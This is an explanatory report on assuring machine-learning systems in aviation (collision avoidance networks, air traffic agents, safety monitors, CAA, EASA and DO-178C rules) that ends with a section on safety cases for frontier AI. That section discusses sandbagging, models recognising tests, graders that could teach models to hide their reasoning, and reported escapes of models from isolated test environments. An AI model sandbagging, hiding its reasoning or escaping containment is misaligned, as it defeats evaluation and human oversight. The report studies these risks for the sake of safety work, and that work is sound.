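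Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), work on this problem in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Their example, pyCASX, has one network for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. They address the conditions in which the networks must work, which have to be established before anyone can argue that pyCASX is safe. They do not make that safety argument themselves.

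The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates two descriptions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers only the ML component. The DLR team derives the second from the first, so that a reviewer can trace each range back to its source. For example, aircraft in the operational domain climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the networks look up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically can therefore close

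2 × 5,000 × 1 = 10,000 feet,

and the vertical network has to handle height differences up to that figure. By the same reasoning, two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each cover 20 nautical miles between them in a minute. That is about 122,000 feet, the largest distance for the horizontal network.

An earlier European research project had defined the domain for the same kind of system with only six attributes. Werner and colleagues count 16 in their own horizontal version, although their table lists 18. The additions include the type of aircraft and how sharply it can turn. These matter because the best advice for an airliner may be useless to an aircraft that turns slowly, and because a definition without aircraft type would allow helicopters into the training data. The team also adds a column for units, which the older definition lacked. The DLR paper's own caption shows why units are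 needed, since it gives the older definition's speeds in feet per minute, which would put the fastest aircraft at 12 knots.

The team reports that it fully met 72.2% of the EASA requirements it considered and partly met the rest, though its table shows 8 out of 11, which is 72.7%. This figure measures how complete the paperwork is by the team's own assessment, not how often the networks give good advice. The team acknowledges that its framework is not enough for a complete assurance case.

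Some of the gaps could affect safety. The domain is defined with exact GPS positions and zero pilot reaction time. If pilots took Pai's three seconds to react, two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots would be one nautical mile nearer before either began to turn. The domain also excludes all adverse weather and any aircraft that do not broadcast their position. It gives distributions only for values that never change, so nobody can yet judge whether a set of test encounters is representative.

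Mathematical proof is more practical for these networks than for the runway camera because they take a few numbers as input rather than millions of pixels. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved that networks similar to those in pyCASX would prevent collisions, provided that the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. Such a proof is only as reliable as the ranges in the operational design domain, so the DLR team's tables could matter a great deal.

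Covering those ranges by testing is much harder. The horizontal network's domain has eight continuous attributes, and dividing each into just ten steps gives 100 million combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) finds that engineers still have no systematic process for showing the completeness that EASA demands.

### Are any of them reliable enough?

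| Example | What it establishes | Failures measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alert | How accurate a sign detector would need to be | None, as nobody tested a network |
| Air traffic control agents | How two programmed agents compare with trainee standards, and how a learned one copes with two aircraft | One loss of separation in 50 simulated hours, for the learned agent |
| Collision avoidance | Which conditions the networks have to cover | None, as the study did not measure advice |

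None of the three shows a failure rate that an operational service could accept. Only the learned agent has anything close to a failure rate, and it is far too high. One loss in 50 hours is 0.02 per hour, and with so few events the true rate could be almost 0.1. Even if each loss counted only as a "significant incident", the mildest class with any effect on safety, the maximum tolerable rate in the CAA's example table would be 10⁻³ per hour. The comparison is rough, because a real sector has many more aircraft and a human controller would catch some of the mistakes. However, the case study warns that people who mostly monitor a machine gradually lose track of the traffic, so the controller may catch fewer mistakes as the agent improves.

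Simulation can give the agent the test hours that the radar display lacked. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a mode of BluebirdDT that runs faster than real time. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the researchers would need 300,000 hours without a loss, or 600,000 half-hour runs, which is a large but conceivable amount of computing. The result would depend on how closely the simulation matches real traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for that match, but the case is unfinished, and the researchers do not yet claim that the twin is good enough for its intended use.

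Pai's target looks within reach mainly because the system leaves most of the task to the pilots. If the system also braked by itself and the tolerable failure rate were 100 times lower, the network's highest acceptable miss rate under the formula would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. That reduction seems small for a hundredfold gain in safety, and it is small only because the formula assumes that the 12 pictures are independent. A direct test doesn't make this assumption, and it would need 1.5 million approaches instead of 15,000.

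The collision avoidance system may need the least testing of the three, because it acts only after controllers have failed. In the approach unit's example, pilots and on-board alarms could fail in one near collision in 100. About 300 encounters without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, if the encounters were representative. The missing distributions would be needed to show that they were.

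*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a learned system at the highest development assurance level. This level applies to functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and the usual limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours, so the argument has to rest mostly on the design.

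## What do aviation regulators accept for machine learning now?

The CAA has published principles and a strategy for artificial intelligence, but no guidance yet on how to assure a machine learning component. It plans to publish initial guidance in early 2027. An airport that wanted to use the runway camera program today would have to argue for it under the same rules as any other change to an air traffic service.

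### The CAA's principles and strategy

The CAA's *Building Trust in AI* (2024), also known as CAP 2970, gives five principles:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome and get help.

The UK government wants regulators in every sector to apply principles like these, so they are very general. The CAA makes them more concrete with examples. In one, an automated air traffic system should meet target levels for loss of separation and collision risk, and put these ahead of fitting more aircraft into the airspace. Project Bluebird's learned agent loses slightly more points for some large detours than for a distant loss of separation, so its developers might have to defend that choice.

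Transparency is probably the principle most likely to stop a project. The CAA raises the possibility of refusing approval to a high-risk system that is not explainable enough, but it gives no test for whether a system is explainable enough and expects the standard to change as methods improve. It also wants developers to demonstrate that a system "always" maintains its target level of safety, which is difficult when most of the evidence is statistical.

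The CAA published its strategy in November 2024. CAP 3064 (CAA, 2024) describes the overall plan, and CAP 3064A (CAA, 2024) explains how the CAA intends to regulate AI. The CAA will use existing regulations wherever possible, and would rather amend guidance and acceptable means of compliance than wait for new laws.

The CAA also says it is unlikely to certify AI models directly. Instead, it will look at the software system that contains the model and what that system is for. This makes sense, because the same network might be safe as an extra warning for a controller but dangerous as the controller's only warning. Somebody still has to examine the model, though, and the CAA does not yet say how.

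CAP 3064A separates "frozen" systems, which stop learning before they go into service, from systems that keep learning while they operate. The industry is concentrating on frozen systems, and the CAA thinks this is reasonable because they are deterministic and therefore more predictable. Their predictability is limited, though, because nobody can infer a frozen network's output for a new image from its outputs for earlier ones. Freezing helps mainly because the test results then apply to the system in use.

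The CAA acknowledges that methods for establishing trust, such as verification, testing and explanation, are not yet mature for most uses of AI in aerospace. If it has the funding, it hopes to review its regulations systematically between 2026 and 2028 and identify where it needs new rules.

*Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter of 9 February from the CAA's chair to three ministers, gives the nearest date for guidance. The CAA expected to finish consulting the industry and other regulators in September 2026, then publish initial guidance for each of its functions, where appropriate, early in 2027. In June 2026 the CAA's web page on AI still listed no guidance on assuring machine learning. It described two programmes for the year, one to map where the industry uses AI and the other to find gaps and overlaps in existing rules.

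The CAA does not ask for an assurance case specifically for machine learning in any of these documents. An air traffic service provider needs a safety case anyway, because rule ATS.OR.205 applies to any change to the functional system, regardless of how the supplier made the software. But the provider has no official guidance on how much evidence is enough, for example about the training data.

### The military notice

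The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the armed forces' aviation, has been more specific. Its notice of 10 October 2025, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, gives guidance on AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The Authority treats AI as one more way to develop a system, so developers need enough evidence of the right kind, as they would for any other method. They should include all the risks from the AI in the system's safety case and say how uncertain they are about the size of those risks.

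The notice lists four sources that may help:

- EASA's roadmap and guidance for AI;
- AMLAS, the University of York's method;
- a process standard that the European and US standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing together;
- objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

The Military Aviation Authority does not choose between them, so the developer proposes an approach and agrees it with the regulator. If the aircraft needs certification, they do this through a formal review item. Air traffic equipment has a similar procedure. If no suitable standard exists, the developer can argue from the basic regulatory principles in the safety case, using trials, tests and analysis. The developer must keep looking for evidence against that argument once the system is in service.

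The Military Aviation Authority suggests that when AI replaces a person or an older program, performance "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces may be an appropriate target. Equivalence is easier to measure than absolute safety, but like any single score, it can hide a weakness, such as poor performance in fog.

The notice also recommends models that stay fixed within a defined operational design domain, and designs that reduce reliance on the AI, such as putting a safety monitor built with traditional techniques around the learned component. The Military Aviation Authority considers this kind of protection very important, and can't currently prescribe a way to deal with AI's assurance problems without it.

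### How a safety monitor works

Suppose a learned agent gives instructions to aircraft, as in Project Bluebird, and a conventional program checks them:

1. The agent proposes an instruction, such as a left turn of ten degrees.
2. The monitor calculates where that aircraft and its neighbours will be over the next few minutes.
3. If any two would come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, the monitor blocks the instruction and alerts a controller.
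4. Otherwise, the instruction goes to the pilot.

In its main safety test, Bluebird's learned agent lost separation once in 50 simulated hours, or 0.02 times an hour. If the monitor misses one unsafe instruction in 1,000, the rate with both in place is

0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

To support that figure with 95% confidence by running the whole system, the developers would need 150,000 hours without a loss. To support the monitor's share, they need only about 3,000 varied unsafe instructions, all blocked, and they can generate those deliberately. They can also read the monitor's code. (If the agent's own rate is really close to 0.1 per hour, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴.)

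The safety argument now depends more on the monitor than on the network, so the monitor needs the higher level of assurance. Multiplying their failure probabilities also assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently, which they would not if both used the same faulty radar position.

A cautious monitor can interrupt the controller too often. The agent in the test gave about 160 instructions an hour for only two aircraft, so a monitor that wrongly blocked one in ten would interrupt the controller about 16 times an hour. The controller might start approving blocked instructions without looking at them.

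Monitors also work only where someone can write explicit rules for what is safe. A monitor can check the separation between aircraft with arithmetic, but it can't check that way whether a program has recognised an aircraft in a picture. Without ground radar to compare with the runway camera's output, a conventional monitor could still check that an aircraft that has just landed does not disappear from one picture to the next. This would catch some misses, but not an aircraft that the program never detected.

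Finally, the system needs a safe action to take after the monitor intervenes. A taxiing aircraft can stop. For drones, the Military Aviation Authority mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches, which would not suit an airliner.

### What DO-178C demands of airborne software

Software on board an aircraft takes a different route to approval. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), EASA's basic requirement is that a system should safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable conditions. EASA accepts the process standard DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C, as a way to show this for software.

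Developers who follow DO-178C break each requirement down until a programmer can turn it directly into code. Take a warning that the pilots have forgotten to lower the landing gear:

1. The high-level requirement is to warn the pilots if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its gear up.
2. The low-level requirement is to read the height and the gear switch ten times a second, and to turn on the warning if the height is under 500 and the switch is at "up".
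3. A programmer writes a line of code that does exactly this.
4. Engineers record the links in both directions, so that every requirement leads to code and every line of code leads back to a requirement.
5. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised.

How thorough the last step has to be depends on the worst effect of a failure:

| Level | Worst effect | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests for the gear warning |
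|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition, shown to change the result by itself | 3 |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision, with both results | 2 |
| C | Major | Each statement | 1 |
| D | Minor | No measurement required | – |

At level A, the three tests could be 400 feet with the gear up, 600 feet with the gear up, and 400 feet with the gear down. Engineers have to explain or remove any code that never runs in a test, which is how they find functions that nobody asked for.

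Traceability links and test coverage measurements do not work for a trained network. The code that runs a network is a short program that multiplies and adds, and processing a single picture runs nearly all of it, so a good network and a useless one would get almost the same test coverage score. Engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, although they can trace the multiplications to a description of the network. Vidot and colleagues point out that engineers therefore cannot use traceability to show that the program does everything it should, and that training may have added behaviour that the usual checks would not reveal.

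SW 01, which covers ground systems, has a less strict traceability objective than DO-178C, which covers airborne software, so the same network could satisfy SW 01's objective and fail DO-178C's. The problem is also much smaller at DO-178C's level D, where developers do not have to check code against low-level requirements. The No Entry sign alert that Pai analysed would probably be level D, because its failure counts as "minor".

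Vidot and colleagues do not expect regulators to change the basic requirement for components that finish learning before they go into service, but the means of compliance and the industry standards have to change.

### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the missing steps with learning assurance. This process grew out of a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine learning for aircraft, and EASA describes the project's report as the first major step in defining it. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the two spent another ten months on the parts they had left out, and EASA used the findings to draft its first guidance. Daedalean hopes to be among the first to get a product approved this way, so it had an interest in a process it could satisfy.

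Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance has the shape of a W, because the trained model needs a cycle of its own before anyone turns it into a program for the aircraft. For Pai's sign detector, the stages might look like this (the details about pictures and conversion are invented):

| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
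|---|---|---|
| Down | Sets requirements for the component and its data | A miss rate of at most 0.1, with pictures of signs in rain and darkness |
| Bottom of the first V | Collects and labels the data, and trains the model | Pictures from 40 airports |
| Middle peak | Verifies the trained model on new data | 26,393 test samples |
| Bottom of the second V | Converts the model into a program for the aircraft's computer | Weights stored with less precision |
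| Up | Verifies the installed program and links the results to the safety assessment | The same tests on the real computer |

The stages overlap with much of AMLAS, but learning assurance produces evidence that the developer has met a set of objectives, whereas AMLAS produces an argument. Requirements lead to data and tests rather than to lines of code. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a machine learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

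EASA wants evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it does as well on new inputs as on those the developers used. In theory, a developer could prove this from the training data. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds on the gap between the error rate that the developer measures and the true one. In the simplest version, if training picks one of *H* possible networks using *n* independent pictures, then with probability 1 − *δ* the gap is at most

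*ε* = √((ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*).

Suppose a network has a million weights and the computer stores each in 32 bits. The number of possible networks is 2 to the power of 32 million, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With a million training pictures and *δ* = 0.001, the gap is at most

√(22,200,000 ÷ 2,000,000) ≈ 3.3.

An error rate cannot be greater than 1, so this bound is useless. The developer would need about 77 billion labelled pictures to bring it down to 0.012, the tolerance in Pai's calculation. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test set is much simpler. If the network is fixed before the test, there is only one candidate, ln *H* is zero, and 26,393 samples are enough.

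Learning assurance also lacks the track record of DO-178C. Regulators trust DO-178C partly because aircraft have flown for decades with software developed under it. Nobody has comparable experience with learned components, so a developer that follows the learning assurance process can show that it took care, but not yet that the process leads to few failures.

### Rules and standards still in draft

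EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote these detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at the lower levels of automation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

EASA's levels depend on how AI and people share the work. The examples here are interpretations:

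| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example | Where EASA deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Runway camera that alerts a controller | NPA 2025-07 |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight | Camera system that also changes the runway lights | NPA 2025-07 |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Agent that runs a sector alone | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 |

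(At level 0, AI processes information that has no link to a decision.)

Public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, and EASA lists its own version of Regulation 2017/373, which covers air traffic services, among the rules involved.

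On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03, a new draft of its concept paper, for comment until 12 August. The EASA (2026) announcement describes guidance on level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Bluebird's learned agent uses reinforcement learning, so the November proposal would not cover it even if a controller approved every instruction.

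EASA does not intend to demand all this for every use of AI. A company may not have to qualify an AI tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. It is not always obvious whether the output has been fully verified. For example, if a tool drafts a list of hazards and an engineer checks each entry, she has not verified that the list is complete.

Changes to European rules do not alter UK law, but the CAA expects them to have some influence because international standards may lead to British products adopting parts of the European approach. The CAA also intends to draw heavily on new industry standards, as it explains in CAP 3064.

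The joint process standard from EUROCAE and SAE is the main one for aviation. It will be ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and is meant for safety-related aeronautical products that use AI. Once regulators recognise it, developers could probably use it for the learned part of a product and DO-178C for the rest. In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority described it as still in development. In May 2026, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a study based on standards, research papers and interviews, still named the lack of established certification guidance as an obstacle to using AI in aviation.

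According to the same study, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before use, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. Learning AI would need extra oversight, including monitoring while it runs. The FAA, the CAA and the Military Aviation Authority therefore all treat a component that keeps learning as a harder problem. In July 2026 the FAA and EASA were still developing guidance on machine learning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

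### Products close to approval

A company can apply before final rules exist. EASA can set special conditions for a single project, and it reports that it already uses its concept papers this way.

PilotEye, a camera system for light aircraft, is probably the furthest along toward certification. It looks for drones, gliders and other hazards that may not broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. Daedalean supplies the neural networks and its US partner Avidyne makes the avionics. According to Daedalean's account in Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application at the same time.

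The expected approval date has slipped several times. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits and the company expected approval by the end of the year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager later suggested a traffic detection system, presumably this one, might be certified early in 2026. Nobody seems to have announced an approval since.

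PilotEye is a favourable case because the pilot is supposed to look out of the window anyway. If the system misses a glider, she is no worse off than she would be without it, unless she has come to rely on it and looks out less. But Daedalean and Avidyne want approval at level C, where the traceability problem applies in full. If they succeed and publish their evidence, other developers will learn what two regulators accepted in place of low-level requirements.

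Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of a runway overrun to be certified before traffic detection systems. EASA is also exploring an automatic taxiing system with Boeing and a large-language-model troubleshooting assistant with the Lufthansa Group. It presents both projects as research partnerships, not approvals.

Airport security already has an approved product. In January 2026 the supplier SeeTrue (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified its software for finding prohibited items in scans of hand luggage. The software had been through the conference's own tests on two scanner models. An airport can use it to show security staff only the images that trigger an alarm, so nobody would look at the image of a bag containing a weapon that the software missed. Testing is easier to rely on here than for a runway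 camera, because officials can choose the prohibited items and pack as many test bags as they like. However, the certificate is about security and is not evidence that an aircraft regulator would accept the same approach.

### Combining a process standard with a safety argument

A process standard sets the same minimum requirements for every supplier and specifies what auditors should check. Auditors can also find errors that nobody could find by reading an argument. For example, if some of the test images were also in the training set, the reported error rate would be too low, and the mistake would be visible only in the data records.

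But a process standard does not establish that the product is safe in a particular place, or give the airport a failure rate. When an approach unit divides up its tolerable rate of swapped callsigns, it needs a number of swaps per hour, which "level C" does not provide. A safety argument starts from the hazard and the place, so it shows which numbers matter. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the skill of the people who write and review it.

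The two fit together if the supplier's process provides evidence for some of the claims in the airport's case. For the runway camera, the division might be:

| Claim in the safety case | Who supports it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed aircraft are tolerable up to a stated rate | Airport | Hazard analysis |
| The program meets its target within its design domain | Supplier | Learning assurance records, independent tests |
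| The installed program is the one that the supplier tested | Both | Version records, checks on site |
| The design domain includes conditions at this runway | Airport | Local traffic and weather compared with the supplier's definition |
| Controllers can cope with misses and false alarms | Airport | Simulator trials |
| All of this remains true | Both | Monitoring in service |

The case is most likely to fail at the fourth row. Suppose the supplier's domain excludes snow, and the airport cites the certificate without reading the domain's definition. The supplier has followed its process and the airport has evidence for its claim that the program works, but nobody has dealt with snow. The airport will notice the missing evidence more easily if it has to write the claim down separately.

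This arrangement would suit the CAA's plan to assess systems rather than models. It is close to what the Military Aviation Authority already recommends, since three of the four sources in its notice describe processes or objectives, and the results go into a safety case. EASA has a different starting point, but it also tells regulators to ask how the evidence about an AI system links to the safety assessment. That link may be harder to check on an airliner, because nobody owns an overall safety case.

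## Can the method carry over to general-purpose AI?

The developer of a large language model cannot state what the program is for or list the conditions in which it works, as the supplier of the runway camera program can. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. People use the same model to draft letters, look for security flaws and plan chemistry experiments. Researchers call the most capable of these models frontier AI, and since 2024 some researchers have argued that developers should write safety cases for them.

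### The 2024 proposals

An early proposal came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They define a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe, even if somebody misused it;
- control: it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it;
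- trustworthiness: it could get past the safeguards, but it would not try;
- deference: people can no longer judge for themselves, but a credible AI adviser considers the model safe.

A developer has to move down this list as its models improve. Arguing inability is enough for a weak model. Once the developer can no longer do that, the next option is control, which works rather like the safety monitor around an air traffic agent.

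Later that year, Buhl and colleagues suggested in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They conceded that nobody yet had a clear idea of what such a case would look like. To justify the method, Clymer and colleagues cited its use in six British industries, while Buhl and colleagues cited its use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Buhl and colleagues also took their definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence, as the CAA had done.

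The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since written a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, have included safety cases in their safety policies.

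### An inability argument, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model and has to show that it will not help criminals break into well-defended company networks. (The laboratory and its figures are invented.) The argument has three steps:

1. The model cannot break into such a network.
2. If it could, the tests would have revealed it.
3. The test results will still hold when people use the model.

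For the first step, the laboratory sets up 30 practice networks and lets the model attack each one ten times. All 300 attempts fail. By the same rule as for failure-free hours, this supports a success rate below 3/300, or 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence. "Cannot" is a much stronger claim. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300, and a criminal who then runs it 1,000 times has a chance of

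1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of getting in at least once. If the ten attempts on each network all fail for the same reason, the laboratory really has about 30 results and can claim only a rate below 10%.

The laboratory could test an easier task instead. A person who can't break into a network with known holes presumably can't break into one without them. This inference is less safe with language models, which sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, so the laboratory would need evidence that a model that fails the easier task would also fail the harder one.

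It would also have to write that reasoning down. Feakins and colleagues criticise AISI's cyber template for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Claims-Argument-Evidence notation exists to prevent this omission. The missing argument would have to explain why a system's failure on the tested tasks rules out success on any others.

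The second step can fail because the testers were less skilled or less patient than the criminals will be. They may have given the model poor instructions, or stopped it after an hour when it needed a day. The step can also fail because the model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A radar display works the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, but a language model may recognise a test from its wording and behave differently.

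Even a small chance of sandbagging weakens the evidence a lot. Say the laboratory starts with an even chance that the model is capable, and a capable model that tries will reveal itself 90% of the time. After the model fails, the chance that it is capable drops to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

If there is also a one in five chance that a capable model would deliberately fail the tests, the answer is 22%. If a capable model would certainly do so, the answer stays at 50%, and the laboratory has learned nothing from the tests.

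In 2024 Anthropic sketched parts of a safety case for a hypothetical model that had reached this stage. The developers in the scenario could not rule out that the model could sandbag its tests, so they could no longer rely on a simple inability argument. The company still faces this problem in its later assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and may realise more often that they are being tested.

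The third step fails if users get more out of the model than the testers did. Users can connect it to new tools, run many copies together, or approach a forbidden request gradually over a long conversation. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with single prompts may not show how models behave in real use. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can also retrain the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

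An assurance case made only at deployment may come too late. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that in 2026 models at several laboratories escaped from test environments that were supposed to be isolated and attacked outside computers.

### What OpenAI wants a training case to cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines that apply before deployment. They cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI believes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

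OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. It therefore wants to require documentation now and a full safety case later.

The guidelines have three parts. The first covers technical safeguards, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of them. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model, monitor it live and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. They should also track how often the model recognises a test, and block progress if that rate exceeds a set threshold. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach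 the model to hide what it is doing.

The second part covers how the company makes decisions. Before a run, staff write down how it might go wrong, which is a reasonable defence against confirmation bias. Several senior leaders then review the safety case, and any of them can veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The leaders responsible for the run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

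The third part is about investigating cases in which a model misbehaved, finding the root cause and disclosing the results.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was that a list of remaining risks leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. The approach unit made this mistake when it assumed that its radar display could endanger aircraft in only two ways.

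The guidelines also leave out deployment, both inside and outside the company. Clymer and colleagues focused more on deployment than on training. A developer could in principle write separate cases for training and deployment, but Feakins and colleagues object to this division because decisions made in training affect which risks appear later. CAP 760 avoids the problem by using a single case for the whole life of a system.

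### Has anyone published a full case?

No laboratory seems to have done so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases as a process and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The paper describes the process, but outsiders would need the cases themselves to check the reasoning.

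The nearest thing is probably Anthropic's August risk report, which the company published with redactions. Its section on misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has a core argument and eight numbered claims. They include:

- models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities (claim 1);
- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely (claim 3);
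- the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong (claim 7).

Claim 7 is a side-claim, and it is to Anthropic's credit that the report argues for it instead of assuming it.

Claim 3 shows how much can depend on the way claims combine. Its conclusion, that the problem is "very unlikely", is stronger than any of its four supporting claims, in which the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Those claims are drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an alignment assessment.

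This can be right if the lines of evidence are independent. If the odds start even, and each of four independent lines of evidence is four times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned, the odds against misalignment rise to 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. But if all four would miss the same well-hidden problem, together they are worth little more than one, and the odds are only about 4 to 1. (These figures are also invented.) A reviewer would therefore want to know what the four have in common.

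The report also contains a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Under SW 01, a separate organisation should assess the analysis when a failure could cause an accident, and Claude is clearly not a separate organisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

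### Comparison with aviation

An air traffic provider starts with several things that a frontier developer lacks:

| | Air traffic safety case | Safety case for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | One service, such as approach control at one airport | Almost anything a user asks for |
| Known operating environment | Stated traffic, staffing and equipment | Any user, tool or computer that the model can reach |
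| Tolerable failure rate | A number, such as 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour | Usually words, such as "very unlikely" |
| Service history | Often years with the same or similar equipment | Months, before a new model replaces it |
| Authority able to refuse | The CAA | In the US, mainly the developer's own managers |

Most of the other difficulties arise because a general-purpose model has no defined use. The unit could work out how often its display may swap callsigns because it knew how controllers use them. Nobody can set such a limit for text in general, because a wrong word is harmless in a poem but could be fatal in a prescription. Developers therefore start from a few catastrophic outcomes and ask whether the model could contribute to them. This gives the argument specific outcomes to address, but leaves out most of the ordinary ways a model could hurt people.

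A phrase like "very unlikely" is a poor substitute for a failure rate because it might mean one chance in 100 or one in a million. If each model had a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the industry released 20 models a year, we could expect a catastrophe about every five years. A developer may have good reason not to give a number it cannot support, but without one the reader cannot tell how much risk the developer is accepting.

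By 1 December 2026 OpenAI's leaders had proposed numerical limits of a different sort, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

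perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8 on this measure, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because it measures ability, it can be used to decide when a developer needs a safety case, but not how much risk the case may accept. Similarly, an aviation regulator could require a safety case for every aircraft above a certain weight without deciding how often such aircraft may crash.

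Service history is limited evidence that a general-purpose AI model is safe. A popular model handles so many requests that it could quickly accumulate a billion uses without a catastrophe, which by the usual rule would support a catastrophe rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per use. But the rule assumes that future use will resemble past use, and one determined attacker can make that assumption false. A rare input can also cause a failure after a long period of normal operation. NATS's flight-planning software ran for almost five years before it received the flight plan that stopped it. The history is also evidence about only one model, which may soon be replaced. OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra about a month after Astra itself.

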